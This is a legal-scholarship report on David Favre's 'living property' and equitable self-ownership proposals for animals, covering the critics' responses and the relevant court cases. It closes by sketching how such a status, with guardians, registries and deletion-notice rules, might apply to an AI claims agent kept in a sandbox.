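# David Favre's "living property" status for animals as a model for AI

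## How did Favre propose to let an animal partly own itself?

Living property is a legal status that David Favre, an American professor of property and animal law, proposed for animals. An animal with this status would still have an owner, but it would also hold rights of its own, some of which courts could enforce against that owner. Favre developed the idea in two law review articles. "Equitable Self-Ownership for Animals" (2000) gives the animal partial ownership of itself. "Living Property" (2010) makes animals a fourth category of property, alongside land, personal property and intellectual property. Favre wrote about animals, so using the status as a model for AI systems, which also have owners, requires a separate argument.

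Favre's proposal addresses a problem with the legal division between persons and things, which common-law countries inherited from Rome. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights, such as a human being or a company. Everything else, including cats and cows, is a thing, and a thing that someone owns is property.

Since the 1860s, lawmakers have limited how owners may treat their animals. New York's anti-cruelty law of 1867 prohibited needlessly beating, mutilating or killing "any living creature", whoever owned it. But these are criminal laws, and the owner's duty under them is owed to the state. If a prosecutor declines to act, the animal has no claim of its own to bring. In his 2000 article, Favre assumed that this should change and asked whether a lawyer could make the change using existing concepts of property law.

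### Two kinds of title

Lawyers call ownership "title," and Favre uses the word to mean a cluster of enforceable rights over an object. These rights were first split in English law in the late Middle Ages, when the king's chancellor began hearing complaints that landowners were using their legal rights unfairly. He would leave a landowner's title in place but order him to use it as he had promised. The rules that grew out of these orders became known as equity, and the trust is the main part of equity still in use.

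Favre gives the example of a parent who puts 1,000 Microsoft shares in a trust for a son. The trustee gets the legal title, which includes the power to sell the shares. The son gets the equitable title, so he receives the income or the growth in value each year for as long as he lives, but he cannot sell the shares. The trustee must run the trust for the son's benefit, not for personal gain.

Favre illustrates split ownership with an imagined couple, the Willards, who own a cat called Zoe. In front of witnesses, they tell a neighbor that Zoe is now his but that they need to keep her for three more months. A court might well treat this as an oral trust. The Willards would keep legal title for the time being, but the neighbor would immediately have an equitable interest, and the Willards could no longer have Zoe put down at will. This protects Zoe only because a second human has an interest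 in her, and Favre proposes giving that interest to the cat herself.

### From the squirrel to the signed deed

Favre's proposal depends on the idea that an animal can own anything, even itself. He compares a rock, a newborn squirrel in Yellowstone, a newborn human called Susan, and Zoe.

Favre concludes that a living being owns itself unless a human has lawfully taken title to it. He compares a rock, a wild squirrel, a child named Susan and a cat named Zoe. The rock belongs to whoever owns the land under it, and even a rock on the moon, which nobody owns, can't own itself because it has no self. No human has title to the squirrel. Neither does the state, though courts have sometimes loosely said otherwise; it only sets the conditions under which people may catch the squirrel. A trapper who catches it may acquire title, but loses that title if it escapes back to the wild. Nobody owns Susan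 either. Her parents have possession of her and considerable control over her, but they may not sell or kill her. Zoe is a living being with interests, like the squirrel and Susan, but the Willards own her because they owned her mother when she was born.

Much of the argument depends on this step, which Favre stipulates more than he demonstrates. The fact that nobody owns the squirrel does not show that the squirrel owns itself, and its self-ownership does not protect it from the trapper. Favre is fairly open about this. He calls the idea a "modest recasting" of existing concepts, which precedent does not require and does little to hinder. The idea lets him describe the next step, in which an owner gives up a claim on an animal, as *returning* something to the animal. Otherwise the owner would be conveying property to a thing that has no capacity to receive it.

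Owners already give up all title when they abandon a pet or release a captured wild animal, so Favre suggests that they could also give up only part of it. The owner would sign a document clearly stating that equitable title passes to the animal, or put the same statement in a will. A legislature could also act without the owner's consent, for example by passing a law that recognizes equitable self-ownership for every primate in human possession, based on scientific evidence about what primates are like.

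A cat cannot keep its own deed, so a later buyer would have no way of knowing about it. Favre suggests tattooing the animal with a universal symbol, or setting up a central registry with some means of identifying the animal. Until such a system exists, the new status would bind only people who knew of it or should have known.

Favre's precedent is the freeing of slaves. In Rome and in the United States, an owner could turn a human being from property into a legal person by a private act, often a will. American courts required no special wording as long as the owner's intention was plain. The US Supreme Court held in 1834 that an owner could renounce his right to a slave "either absolutely, or in any modified manner". The government could also free slaves against their owners' will, as the Emancipation Proclamation did. Favre says in a footnote that he means no slight to the people who were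 enslaved and wants only to show that the law has changed beings from property into legal persons before.

The history of freeing slaves also shows that an owner's signature can be enough, which matters because Favre's scheme is meant to start without new legislation. The phrase "any modified manner" gives him some support for a partial renunciation of ownership, but freed slaves ordinarily stopped being property, and Favre wants the animal to remain property.

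### Why the human keeps legal title

Favre had several reasons for proposing only partial self-ownership. Most domestic animals cannot look after themselves, and the law now uses ownership to identify who must feed them and pay for the harm they do. Some states once barred owners from freeing old or sick slaves, presumably to stop owners from avoiding the cost of care. An owner who keeps legal title to an animal likewise cannot avoid that cost by freeing it.

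A self-owned animal could also still be sold. In Favre's example, a racehorse called Midnight might sell for less after becoming self-owned, because the buyer would have to take her interests into account. Favre gives a qualified yes to racing self-owned horses, but a no to greyhound racing as it was then run. Since one state may recognize the status while its neighbor does not, the human's retained legal title means that someone is answerable for the animal wherever it travels. Favre writes that a dead animal is "no different than a rock", and when the animal dies, the equitable title returns to the human, who then owns the body outright.

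Favre then drops the word "trustee" for Zoe's human. In an ordinary trust, the property and the beneficiary are separate, as when shares are held for a son, but Zoe is both. Favre acknowledges this "blending" and says that he used the trust only as a bridge. A trustee accounts for money, but Zoe's human has to account for how well she lives, so Favre calls that human her guardian and wants courts to judge the guardian as they would a parent. The standards would come from anti-cruelty law and from the law of parent and child. Parents may raise children as they see fit, but they may not abuse them and must get them medical care even where their religion forbids it. If Zoe's humans divorced and could not agree on who should have her, a judge would decide based on what was best for Zoe, not who had paid for her.

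The arrangement is odd whichever word is used. Under trust law, a trustee must ignore his own advantage, but Favre's guardian may race the horse and keep at least part of the winnings. A trustee can sell the shares and buy others for the son, but a guardian who sells Zoe is selling the beneficiary. The comparison with parents also fails here, because parents cannot sell their children. So the guardian owes the animal more than an owner does now, but less than a trustee owes a beneficiary or a parent owes a child. Favre leaves judges to decide exactly how much by balancing the guardian's wishes and means against the animal's needs.

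### Zoe and the cigarettes

Suppose that Zoe's keeper enjoys stubbing out lit cigarettes on her. This is a crime under ordinary law, but the state may decide not to prosecute. Even a conviction would not cover her vet bills, and nobody can sue on Zoe's behalf, because in civil law only her keeper has an interest in her.

Now suppose that an earlier owner had transferred Zoe's equitable title to her. The state can still prosecute, but Zoe also has a civil claim. Because her guardian is the defendant, the court appoints a guardian ad litem, who represents a party in a single case when that party can't represent itself. Favre regards this as routine, and notes that Virginia courts appointed counsel for slaves in at least two cases. The guardian ad litem can ask for an injunction ordering the keeper to stop, for the cost of veterinary treatment, and possibly for damages for pain and suffering.

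Favre does not fully explain what would happen to the money an animal wins in court. In his scheme, self-owned animals can hold property, even a bank account, but the guardian manages it as trustee. The man who burned Zoe would therefore control her damages, unless the court also took her away from him. Family courts can remove children in this way, and Favre would presumably give courts the same power over animals, since he borrows so much else from family law.

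### Can property hold rights?

Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, thinks that no arrangement of this kind can work while the animal remains property. He is a leading abolitionist, meaning that he wants to end all ownership of animals. In *Animals as Property*, Francione (1996) argued that when the law supposedly balances human interests against animal interests, the result is fixed in advance, because the human has rights, including the right of property, and the animal is the property. He cites how courts have interpreted the ban on "unnecessary" suffering. An English judge said in 1889 that a procedure could count as necessary if the animal would not otherwise be fit for its ordinary use. So if people may eat cattle, dehorning and castrating them also count as necessary. Francione adds that almost every American anti-cruelty statute exempts farming, experiments and hunting.

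At a 1999 conference in New York where Favre also spoke, Francione said that weighing an owner's interests against an animal's was like weighing his own interests against his bracelet's, according to the transcript, *The Legal Status of Nonhuman Animals* (2002). When William Reppy of Duke University suggested reforming the treatment of animals within property law, Francione responded by citing the slave codes. Some of them presumed that a master who killed a slave for no reason was temporarily insane, because a slave was such valuable property. Francione said that a rule reducing the number of whippings allowed from five a week to three would be tinkering.

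Francione notes that enslaved Americans were legally both persons and property, but in practice were treated as property. This is a stronger objection to Favre's scheme than a general complaint about anti-cruelty laws. Favre treats the law of slavery as a record of how people stopped being property, while Francione takes it as proof that a being can have both statuses and gain nothing from it. His later essay *Animals Property and Personhood*, in The Philosopher, makes the same judgment of animal welfare law, which turned animals into what he calls quasi-persons. He argues that quasi-persons are still things as long as someone owns them.

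In *Living Property*, Favre says the often-repeated claim that property cannot hold rights is "without support". On his broad definition, a being has a legal right if some court can and will take one of its interests into account. Animals therefore already have some rights, because anti-cruelty laws make courts consider their interests. Rights can also come gradually. Married women in the United States, for example, were legal persons long before they controlled their own property or could vote. Favre also disagrees with the abolitionists on ethics, since he sees nothing wrong with a community where people own and use animals, provided that it treats them well.

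Favre's argument depends heavily on how he defines a right. At the 1999 conference a moderator raised a similar argument, that a duty to treat animals decently implies a right on their side, and the animal rights lawyer Steven Wise replied that anyone who believed it should try filing a lawsuit for an animal. Favre can answer this objection because his 2010 article ranks rights by who may enforce them and counts those that only the state can enforce as weak. But then the rights he can point to are ones that Francione considers worthless. Favre has shown that an owned being can hold a right in some sense, but not that the stronger rights he wants would hold up in a dispute with an owner.

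In *Ownership and Justice for Animals* (2009), the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane disputes the idea of ownership behind the objection. He follows the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, who divided ownership into eleven standard elements, including the rights to possess a thing, use it, take income from it and transfer it. Someone can lack some of these and still be an owner. Owning a barrel of beer, for example, doesn't automatically entitle a person to sell glasses of it in the street. If ownership doesn't require total control, the concept doesn't prevent the law from giving an owned animal rights against its owner.

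Cochrane gives two examples of owned things with rights. Corporations have owners and are also legal persons, so something can be owned and still have rights. But a company's rights mostly serve its owners, and an animal needs rights that serve the animal. Britain's ban on producing foie gras is a better example, because it gives geese a right not to be force-fed, against the interests of farmers, chefs and diners.

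Cochrane then asks whether ownership itself wrongs an animal whose interests count equally with ours. Adult humans need to direct their own lives, so being someone's possession harms them. Most domestic animals, he argues, cannot form or revise a plan of life, so possessing, using or even selling them need not harm them, as long as they neither suffer nor die for it. That condition would end meat production and painful experiments, but would still allow something like a free-range farm that never kills its hens or cows. He applies this condition to everyone, says that he is not defending current practice, and allows that great apes and dolphins may have a stronger claim to liberty. He tries to show only that some forms of owning animals are compatible with justice, not that owning them is justified.

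The two camps are still arguing. Holroyd (2024) groups Favre and Cochrane together as "non-abolitionists", and Fernandez (2020), in *Not Quite Property, Not Quite Persons*, supports Favre's direction but treats it as only the property side of the work. Cochrane's logic seems stronger. Francione himself wrote in 1996 that a ban on particular experiments, whatever their benefits to humans, would recognize an interest that owners cannot trade away. Much of the disagreement is about words, since Francione called such a ban the beginning of the end of property status, while Cochrane would call it a right that an owned animal holds.

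The rest of Francione's objection is a prediction about how courts and legislatures behave when owners' money is at stake, and he can cite a long record. Much of that record comes from laws that only prosecutors can enforce, whereas under equitable self-ownership Zoe's representative could sue without a prosecutor's permission. But a judge would still have to weigh the guardian's wishes against the cat's needs, under a scheme that expects guardians to keep using and selling their animals.

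## What rights does "living property" carry, and who can enforce them?

A right does little for an animal if nobody will go to court to enforce it. In *Living Property*, Favre therefore sorts animal rights by who may enforce them, using the analogy of a card game. Each card is a legal right, and the government is the dealer. People who hold cards can vote to make the government deal some to beings that have none, and courts can take back a card that the constitution did not allow. Someone other than the holder can play a card, as parents do for their children, and a human has to play every card that an animal holds.

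The color of a card shows who may play it. Only a prosecutor can play a red card, which Favre calls a weak right. Private people or groups can play a blue card, a strong right. A court-appointed representative plays a green card, or preferred right, in the animal's own name. Cards of different colors can cover the same protection. If a man's neighbor beats him, the state can prosecute the neighbor (red) and the man can also sue (blue). A beaten dog usually has only the red card.

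### Prosecutors, private groups and the animal itself

On Favre's account, New York's 1867 cruelty law gave animals a right to be free from needless pain and a right to food. Because these rights come from criminal law, prosecutors enforce them, but an animal still has them when a prosecutor does nothing. Legislatures have granted such rights unevenly. When Favre wrote, Michigan protected zoo animals from torture but exempted zoos from the duty of care, so a zookeeper could in theory let an animal starve without facing charges.

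The New York law also provided blue cards for a time. It let agents of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA), a private charity, arrest offenders and take them to court, and the society kept the fines. In 1889 it prosecuted 949 cases, which Favre doubts public prosecutors would have brought. New York later let only the government prosecute, which left the animals with only the red copy.

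Favre's modern example of a blue card comes from North Carolina, where a statute lets private parties bring civil suits to enforce the cruelty laws. In December 2004 the Animal Legal Defense Fund (ALDF), an advocacy group, sued Barbara and Robert Woodley, who were keeping more than 300 dogs in terrible conditions. The court ordered the dogs out of the house and gave ALDF title to them, and the group found homes for almost all of them. The Woodleys appealed, arguing that the state could not let people sue if they had suffered no injury themselves, and lost in 2007. Prosecutors filed charges only after ALDF had sued, and Favre doubts they would have done so without the suit.

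This case is the best evidence for Favre's scheme, because a private group used the law to take animals from their owners while the animals remained property. But the statute allows only court orders, not damages, and ALDF had to pay its lawyers and house hundreds of dogs for months. A blue card therefore protects an animal only to the extent that a private group will pay to enforce it.

Fernandez describes a Canadian case that shows what can happen without such a statute. Two advocacy groups asked an Alberta court to declare that the city of Edmonton was keeping Lucy, a zoo elephant, in unlawful distress, so that she could move to a warmer sanctuary with other elephants. The majority of the Alberta Court of Appeal dismissed the case as an abuse of process because the local humane society and the attorney general were responsible for enforcing the animal protection law. It did not decide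 the question of standing, the right to bring a claim.

For green cards, Favre relies mainly on pet trusts. Section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for states to adopt, lets a person leave money in trust for an animal's care until the animal dies. If the trust document names nobody to enforce it, a court can appoint someone, and anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can request the appointment. Favre concludes that the pet holds equitable title to the money and could sue a bad trustee through a court-appointed lawyer.

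That goes somewhat beyond the wording of section 408, which gives enforcement to "a person appointed" and does not say that the animal is the plaintiff. A pet trust may therefore be closer to a blue card than Favre allows. Courts have appointed people to look after animals' interests, though. A Florida court did so in 2002 for the beneficiaries of a chimpanzee care trust, and a federal court in Virginia did so in 2007 for 48 pit bulls that the government had taken in the case against the football player Michael Vick. In another 2007 case, over a dead man's dog, the guardian ad litem's role was to advise the judge, which is a much smaller job than suing an owner. The judge wrote that the guardian was "not an advocate for the dog" and should find out what was best for its welfare.

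Favre thinks the remaining step is small. If North Carolina added "or domestic animal" to its list of those who may sue, its domestic animals would hold a green card.

### The eight rights

Favre offers a list of rights for living property, which he calls a starting point for discussion:

1. freedom from any use that the law forbids
2. protection from harm
3. adequate care
4. enough space to live in
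5. a proper owner, able and willing to look after the animal
6. ownership of property
7. a part in contracts
8. the power to bring tort claims, meaning civil claims for wrongful injury

Favre expects legislatures and courts to grant these rights piecemeal, for some species before others. The first three build on existing cruelty law but go beyond it. For example, a sow kept on concrete all her life may show no pain or stress, but Favre thinks her owner has wronged her if she has never put her snout in the dirt.

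Favre proposes a right to living space in place of a right to liberty, which owned animals cannot have because owning them involves confining them. A chimpanzee could use this right to challenge the size of its enclosure, but not its status as property. Favre gives the example of the Detroit Zoo, which moved its chimpanzees from rooms the size of prison cells to a four-acre exhibit where they could live in a group and get away from visitors. He considered only the new exhibit acceptable.

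The right to be properly owned lets a court take an animal from an owner who cannot or will not care for it, without compensating the owner. Favre thinks the law should sometimes act early. If someone dies and leaves six horses to an unemployed 22-year-old who cannot feed them, for example, he would have the law make the heir give them up before they start to starve. The same right would apply in divorces, as Favre had already proposed for Zoe. It is perhaps the most radical right on the list, because it makes ownership conditional on caring for the animal well.

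As in the 2000 scheme, animals would own property through trusts. Favre supports this on moral as well as practical grounds. He argues that if a racehorse wins $100,000, some of the money should be set aside for the horse because its labor earned it. He would also give elephants and chimpanzees a share in the copyright of pictures they make.

The right to contract would give an animal an equitable interest in any contract about it, though the animal could not make a contract independently of its owner. If a zoo pays $100,000 to borrow a panda for the summer, part of the benefit should go to the panda. A contract that violated her rights would be void and would count as evidence that her owner was unfit.

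An animal could bring a tort claim against whoever injured it, at least in the worst cases, and keep the damages. In an earlier article, Favre suggested that judges could create this claim themselves, as a new tort of intentional interference with an animal's fundamental interests.

### Ten percent for the horse

In his 2010 article, Favre suggests that when an animal sells for more than $10,000, the law could require 10% of the price to go into a trust for the animal's well-being. If a horse sold for $40,000, the trust would get $4,000 and the seller would keep $36,000.

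The percentage applies to the whole price, not only the part above $10,000, so a seller who gets $10,500 keeps $9,450, less than one who gets exactly $10,000 and keeps all of it. A seller would do better to accept $10,000 than any higher price below about $11,111. A legislature could easily fix this by applying the percentage only to the amount above $10,000, in which case the $40,000 horse would get $3,000.

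The effect of the money is less clear, because Favre does not say who would run the trust or what it could pay for. The buyer already has a duty to feed and stable the horse, so if the trust paid for ordinary hay, the buyer would save money and the horse would gain nothing. The $4,000 would help the horse only if it bought something beyond the owner's duty, or if it were still there when an owner ran out of money.

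### When the animal's card loses

An animal can have a legal right and still lose in a particular case. Favre imagines a young man who sets his neighbor's dog on fire because he wants to smell burning flesh. A prosecutor who asserts the dog's right against him will almost certainly win. Favre then imagines a university researcher who burns a dog's skin to study how burns heal. The dog's pain may be the same, but the researcher is not liable because cruelty laws exempt scientific research, as New York's did in 1867. Because the legislature has already decided the matter, no judge or jury weighs the dog's pain against the value of the experiment.

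Favre cites *Winter v. NRDC*, a 2008 US Supreme Court case, as one where judges did do some weighing. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had won a preliminary injunction against Navy sonar training because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The Navy's own figures implied 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and about 170,000 disturbances of their behavior. The Supreme Court sided with the Navy, saying that it did not question the seriousness of the plaintiffs' interests but that the need for a trained antisubmarine force outweighed them.

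Favre reads this as the whales' blue card losing to a stronger one, but it is doubtful that the whales held a card at all. The environmental statute required the Navy to study the effects of its actions but did not forbid it to hurt whales, and the majority weighed only harm to animals that the plaintiffs "study and observe." Favre concedes in a footnote that the Court had to speak of the humans' interests because the whales had no standing, though he thinks the humans were standing in for them. His other point about the case is more convincing. The Court never said how it measured either side's interests, so nobody could have predicted the result from a rule. An animal suing its owner under a balancing test would face the same uncertainty.

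### What courts and legislatures have done

Courts have so far accepted that animals could be given the right to sue in their own names, but have not found that anyone has given it to them. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a suit over Navy sonar in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises, the federal appeals court for the western states saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not authorize "a suit in the name of an animal," as it already does for corporations and ships. But the animals lost because the court found that Congress had not authorized such a suit in the statutes at issue.

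The same court followed that decision in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a macaque, had taken pictures of himself with a photographer's camera, and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals claimed the copyright for him. The case tested Favre's suggestion that animals should own their creative work, and the claim failed because the Copyright Act does not let animals sue. In *Should Nonhuman Animals Be Recognized Legally as Persons?*, Favre (2024) finds the court's reasoning somewhat encouraging because it suggests that Congress could give animals legal personhood if it did so explicitly.

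*Justice v. Vercher* tested an animal's right to file tort claims in state court. Justice was a horse whose former owner had pleaded guilty to criminal neglect, and the Animal Legal Defense Fund sued her in his name for the cost of his continuing care. In 2022 the Oregon Court of Appeals held that a horse has no legal capacity to sue. The state could prosecute Justice's owner for neglecting him, but he could not bring a civil claim of his own. The decision also makes it less likely that judges will recognize such rights without waiting for a legislature, a possibility Favre had left open in 2010.

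Legislatures have moved further, mostly for pets. According to Favre's *The future of animal law* (Michigan Bar Journal, about mid-2025), owners in every state can now leave money in trust for a pet, and judges in five states may consider the animal's interests when a divorcing couple fights over it. Alaska was the first of the five. The older approach treats the pet as an asset, so a court might give the pet to one spouse and half its price to the other. Fernandez reports that Kathy Hessler of Lewis and Clark Law School attributes the reform's success in Alaska and Illinois to their laws' use of "well-being" instead of "best interests," a phrase judges and legislators associate with children.

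These laws partly protect the right to be properly owned that Favre proposes for animals. However, the pet is not a party to the case, and the laws apply only when two people are already in court, so they don't help a dog whose owners stay together.

The law on damages has changed less. Favre writes that in most states, someone who deliberately harms a pet owes no more than its market value, though some states add reasonable veterinary costs. In a 2008 Illinois case, the trial judge valued an injured dog at $200, but the appeals court raised the award to at least the $4,782.72 that the owners had spent on treatment. The money compensated the owners, and the dog had no claim of its own.

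### A better label, or a halfway status?

Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, wants stronger protection for animals but no new rights. In *Animals as More Than "Mere Things," But Still Property* (2016), he finds the label "living property" somewhat useful because it is less associated with legal rights than "sentient property." But taken literally, it covers houseplants and worms, so it needs exclusions. Favre limits the category for now to vertebrates that someone owns.

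Cupp's larger complaint is that the "living property" label comes with the power to make contracts and file tort suits, which he calls an "undesirable new rights paradigm." He suggests that legislatures adopt the phrase without the rights. Animals would then be a special kind of personal property rather than a fourth category of property. France did something similar when it changed its civil code to describe animals as living beings with feelings but kept them as property. Cupp hopes that such wording will gradually change how people treat animals.

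Cupp has two main reasons for opposing rights for animals. One is that courts have tied rights to duties, as a New York appeals court did in 2014 when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person. Favre notes in his article that the law imposes no duties on infants either. Cupp would answer that infants are human, and that even corporations have rights only as proxies for humans. He also fears that ranking beings by mental ability would eventually hurt people with severe cognitive disabilities, because some chimpanzees would outrank them. That worry applies to arguments based on intelligence, but it has less force against Favre, who bases an animal's claim on its having interests at all.

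Cupp's model statute would require owners to take an animal's capacity for pain or distress "appropriately" into account. The most ambitious of his three versions has no exemption for farming, so it could be tougher on owners than many current laws. But it does not specify who could sue. Unless a legislature added that, protecting the Woodleys' dogs would still have depended on a prosecutor.

Fernandez, by contrast, accepts Favre's work on the property side and wants to add a second label, so that an animal would be both quasi-property and a quasi-person. "Quasi" here means having some but not all of a thing's features. She argues that the label describes animals as they already are, because people own them and cruelty laws give them a few rights that humans must enforce. She also thinks courts would accept it more readily. She suspects that most judges hear "human being" when a lawyer says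 "person," so the idea of a chimpanzee as a person provokes outrage.

Fernandez does not expect full personhood to achieve much by itself. An Argentine court declared an orangutan called Sandra a person in 2015, but when Fernandez wrote, Sandra was still in the closed zoo in Buenos Aires. The same doubt applies to quasi-personhood, since the status alone does not provide an animal with a lawyer. Favre's 2010 article already gives animals a "limited legal personality" whenever a law lets them sue in their own names, so her proposal adds few rights. Mainly, judges would find it harder to dismiss a claim on the ground that animals are property and so cannot be persons. For enforcement, she proposes something like a blue card and suggests that Canadian legislatures let animal protection groups bring civil suits or private prosecutions.

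### Favre's recent position

Favre's use of the word "right" has since become stricter. In 2010 he insisted that animals already had legal rights, even if most were weak. In his 2024 article on laboratory animals, he wrote that a being which is not a legal person "can have no rights," and that the federal Animal Welfare Act currently gives animals none. He is now close to Cupp on what to call existing protections, but they still disagree about what should come next, because Favre wants Congress to make laboratory animals legal persons for limited purposes.

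Favre's draft wording would let any human or nonprofit corporation ask a federal court for permission to act on behalf of particular laboratory animals, after showing enough interest and resources. The court could then stop an experiment that broke the existing rules, or order proper care. The proposal would not end animal research, since the Act accepts some pain for science, and it would not make chickens or pet dogs legal persons. Favre thinks rights for farm animals are nearly impossible in the near term because billions of dollars are at stake.

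Favre also now claims less for the label. His 2025 encyclopedia entry describes companion animals as moving out of ordinary personal property into a category that "may be referred to as 'living property'." In his Michigan article, he expects some states to amend their constitutions within about three decades to recognize animals' interests, though they may use a phrase other than "living property." For farm animals, he looks to an international treaty, because producers compete globally and a country that raises its standards alone puts its own producers at a disadvantage.

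Favre also admits that enforcement would be difficult in practice for laboratory animals, because the public usually doesn't know what happens inside a laboratory. Even a group with the right to sue might never learn that it had a case.

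## What would the same status look like for an AI system?

Nobody appears to have published a version of Favre's scheme for AI. Gellers, in *Rights for Robots*, uses ideas from animal rights and the rights of nature to assess the legal status of robots, and other writers have proposed a partial legal status for AI systems. This report adapts the version below from Favre's two articles. He has not proposed it, and his 2010 article would exclude AI because it traces a being's interests to its DNA.

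Suppose an insurance company has used the same AI agent for three years to handle storm-damage claims. The agent reads the files, writes to customers and settles small claims without asking anyone. It also keeps notes on past cases and uses them in new ones. The insurer licenses the underlying model from an AI developer and rents the computers from a cloud company.

### Who would hold the two titles

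The claims agent consists of several kinds of property with three owners, whereas a cat is a single object that usually has one. The cloud company owns the chips, which are ordinary personal property. The insurer owns the agent's notes and instructions. The developer controls the model weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model, and protects them mainly as a trade secret, a protection that ends if the weights become public. Copyright covers the human-written code around the weights, but it may not cover the weights themselves, because a training process generates them.

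In a footnote to his 2000 article, Favre sets nonphysical property aside. His proposal could still extend to AI systems, because people already put copyrights and other intangible property in trust. His 2010 rules about who first owns an animal also adapt fairly easily. Favre would give a genetically engineered animal to its creator, and a clone to whoever owned the source DNA unless a contract said otherwise. By analogy, the developer would own the model it trained and any copies, subject to its contract with the insurer.

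The AI system would hold the equitable title, meaning a right to have the weights, notes and computers managed partly for its benefit. Which copy counts as "the system" is a separate problem. If the owners created this title by deed, both the developer and the insurer would have to sign, since neither can give away what the other owns. A registry could replace the tattoo that Favre suggested for animals by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

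Favre's guardian is whoever holds legal title. If the agent has three owners, a statute would have to choose one of them as guardian. The insurer is the obvious choice because it controls the agent's daily work. It would be like the daughter in one of Favre's examples, who borrows her father's racehorse for five years. She can race the horse but not sell it, while her father can sell it without regard to her interests. The developer could likewise withdraw the model, so the developer would need duties too. In Favre's 2010 article, an owner cannot escape responsibility by handing the animal to someone else, which offers a basis for those duties.

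Corporate ownership is a bigger difficulty. Favre suggests that the law might bar corporations from owning animals, or limit how many they can own, because a global corporation with a million pigs has no particular concern for any one of them. Under the same ban, almost nobody could own an advanced AI system. A more practical rule would require the company to name a human officer who answers to the court for the system's treatment. The officer would still work for the company, so a court would appoint a guardian ad litem for the system whenever its interests conflicted with the company's.

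### Adapting the eight rights

The right not to be put to prohibited uses carries over to AI with little change. Favre presumes that people may use an animal in any way the law has not forbidden, so a legislature could ban one use of AI at a time without settling the status of AI in general. It might ban selling customers the chance to torment an agent, for example, while still allowing AI to handle insurance claims. To give the AI a right, the ban would have to be for the system's own sake. A law against using AI for fraud gives the AI no right because it protects people, just as a leash law gives a dog no right.

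The right to a fit owner would matter most when a company fails. Creditors of a bankrupt developer would want to sell its weights to the highest bidder. Favre would still allow foreclosure on animals, but he would consider letting the state or a designated organization challenge a transfer that was bad for the animal. A court could similarly refuse a buyer who lacked the means to maintain the AI system.

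Protection from harm needs a new meaning for software, which has no body to injure. Possible harms include permanent deletion, retraining that overwrites stable preferences, and long exposure to abuse, but these are harms only if the system has interests. Even then, a close copy of animal law would not forbid deletion, because most cruelty laws, as Favre notes, let owners kill their animals and regulate only the method. The AI equivalent might require notice and an archived copy. It would also allow retraining for a good reason, since cruelty laws usually forbid only unnecessary suffering.

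The status also would not give an agent a right to copy itself. Favre calls reproduction a critical interest of dogs and cats, but cites laws requiring their sterilization as an example of public policy overriding an animal's interest. A government could restrict an AI system's copying on similar grounds.

Care for an AI system would include electricity, maintenance and security. But Favre also wants owners to let animals use their natural abilities, so he objects to keeping a sow on concrete. This duty works poorly for AI because the developer chooses the system's abilities, and could meet the duty by training a system only to process claims. A legislature would therefore need a minimum standard that did not depend on the system's design.

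Living space might mean enough computing power and memory for the agent to function properly, but it would not include unrestricted internet access. Favre keeps his Icelandic sheep behind fences, partly because he could not otherwise protect others from a 220-pound ram. By the same reasoning, a company could confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The agent's representative could object to conditions in the sandbox but not to the confinement itself, which makes the scheme more attractive to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

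The purpose of the last three rights is less clear. A horse's money can buy veterinary treatment, but it's hard to say what an AI system's money should buy. If the developer sold its model for $2 million and the law applied Favre's 10% rule, the trust would get $200,000. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. Storing that much data costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices, so the trust could pay for more than 300 years of storage. Running the model would use up the money much faster, but might not benefit the model.

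Favre's inheritance rule would also need to change. He presumes that when a self-owned animal dies, its remaining assets go to the holder of legal title. Under the same rule, an AI company could collect a system's savings by deleting it, so the money should go to someone else.

The contract right would partly work. If the insurer rented out its agent for a banned use, the contract would be void and would count as evidence that the insurer was an unfit owner. But giving the agent a share of a lawful rental fee, or paying it damages, raises the same question as the trust. An order to stop the mistreatment would help the agent more than money would, which Favre says is often true for animals.

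Money has a clearer use when the AI system is the defendant. In his 2000 article, Favre proposes letting people sue a self-owned animal for harm it caused. Similarly, if an AI agent wrongly rejected a customer's insurance claim, she could collect from the agent's trust. This would protect the customer rather than the agent, and she would still need the right to sue the insurer, which could otherwise escape liability by giving risky work to an agent with very little money.

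### A rule for each grade of enforcement

A statute could include one rule at each of Favre's three grades:

- **Weak right.** Using a registered AI system for a purpose on a banned list is an offense, which only the attorney general can prosecute.
- **Strong right.** A nonprofit organization can ask a court to make an owner follow the care rules, or to transfer the system to a better owner. It cannot collect damages.
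- **Preferred right.** A company must notify a court before permanently deleting the last copy of a registered system. The court appoints a representative, who can oppose the deletion in the system's own name.

The second rule follows the North Carolina statute that the Animal Legal Defense Fund used to rescue the Woodleys' dogs. As with laboratory animals, outsiders would rarely know about mistreatment, so the rule would achieve little unless companies also had to keep and disclose records. The third rule applies only to the last copy because companies start and stop running copies constantly, and no court could review each one.

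### The nearest published proposals

The closest match to living property is probably the proposal in Tait's *Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025). Tait would keep conscious AI systems as property for a transitional period and give them welfare protections like those of animals. He sorts systems into five tiers by consciousness, self-awareness and agency. Animal-style protection begins at the third tier. Systems in the fourth are still property, with stronger oversight and liability. Those in the fifth get limited civil rights but no right to vote or reproduce. He uses the word "slave" deliberately, expecting it to create pressure for better treatment.

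Tait places nearly all current language models in the second tier, which has no welfare protections, so the claims agent would get none. His scoring rule is also questionable. A system's tier depends on its lowest score, so one that could suffer intensely but had little agency would rank near the bottom. Animal law, by contrast, forbids burning a dog no matter how well it pursues goals. Tait partly avoids the problem for systems with several "selves" by basing their minimum protection on consciousness alone, and he could sensibly extend that exception to every system.

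Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, starts from partial legal capacity in German civil law, which lets an entity hold some rights and duties but not all. She thinks this could suit AI if lawyers stop treating personhood as all or nothing. As Tait reads her, the system would base an AI's rights and ownership status on its function in society, not its inner qualities. The claims agent might then be able to make settlements because its job requires it, but have no protection from mistreatment.

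Mocanu also discusses an idea closer to Favre's, a category of "non-personal subjects" between persons and things. In one version, animals in this category would have a single right, to have their interests considered in any legal decision that affects them. That is almost exactly what Favre meant by a legal right in 2010. But she is wary of reasoning from animals to AI, because the analogy suggests a single scale that ranks entities by how closely they resemble humans.

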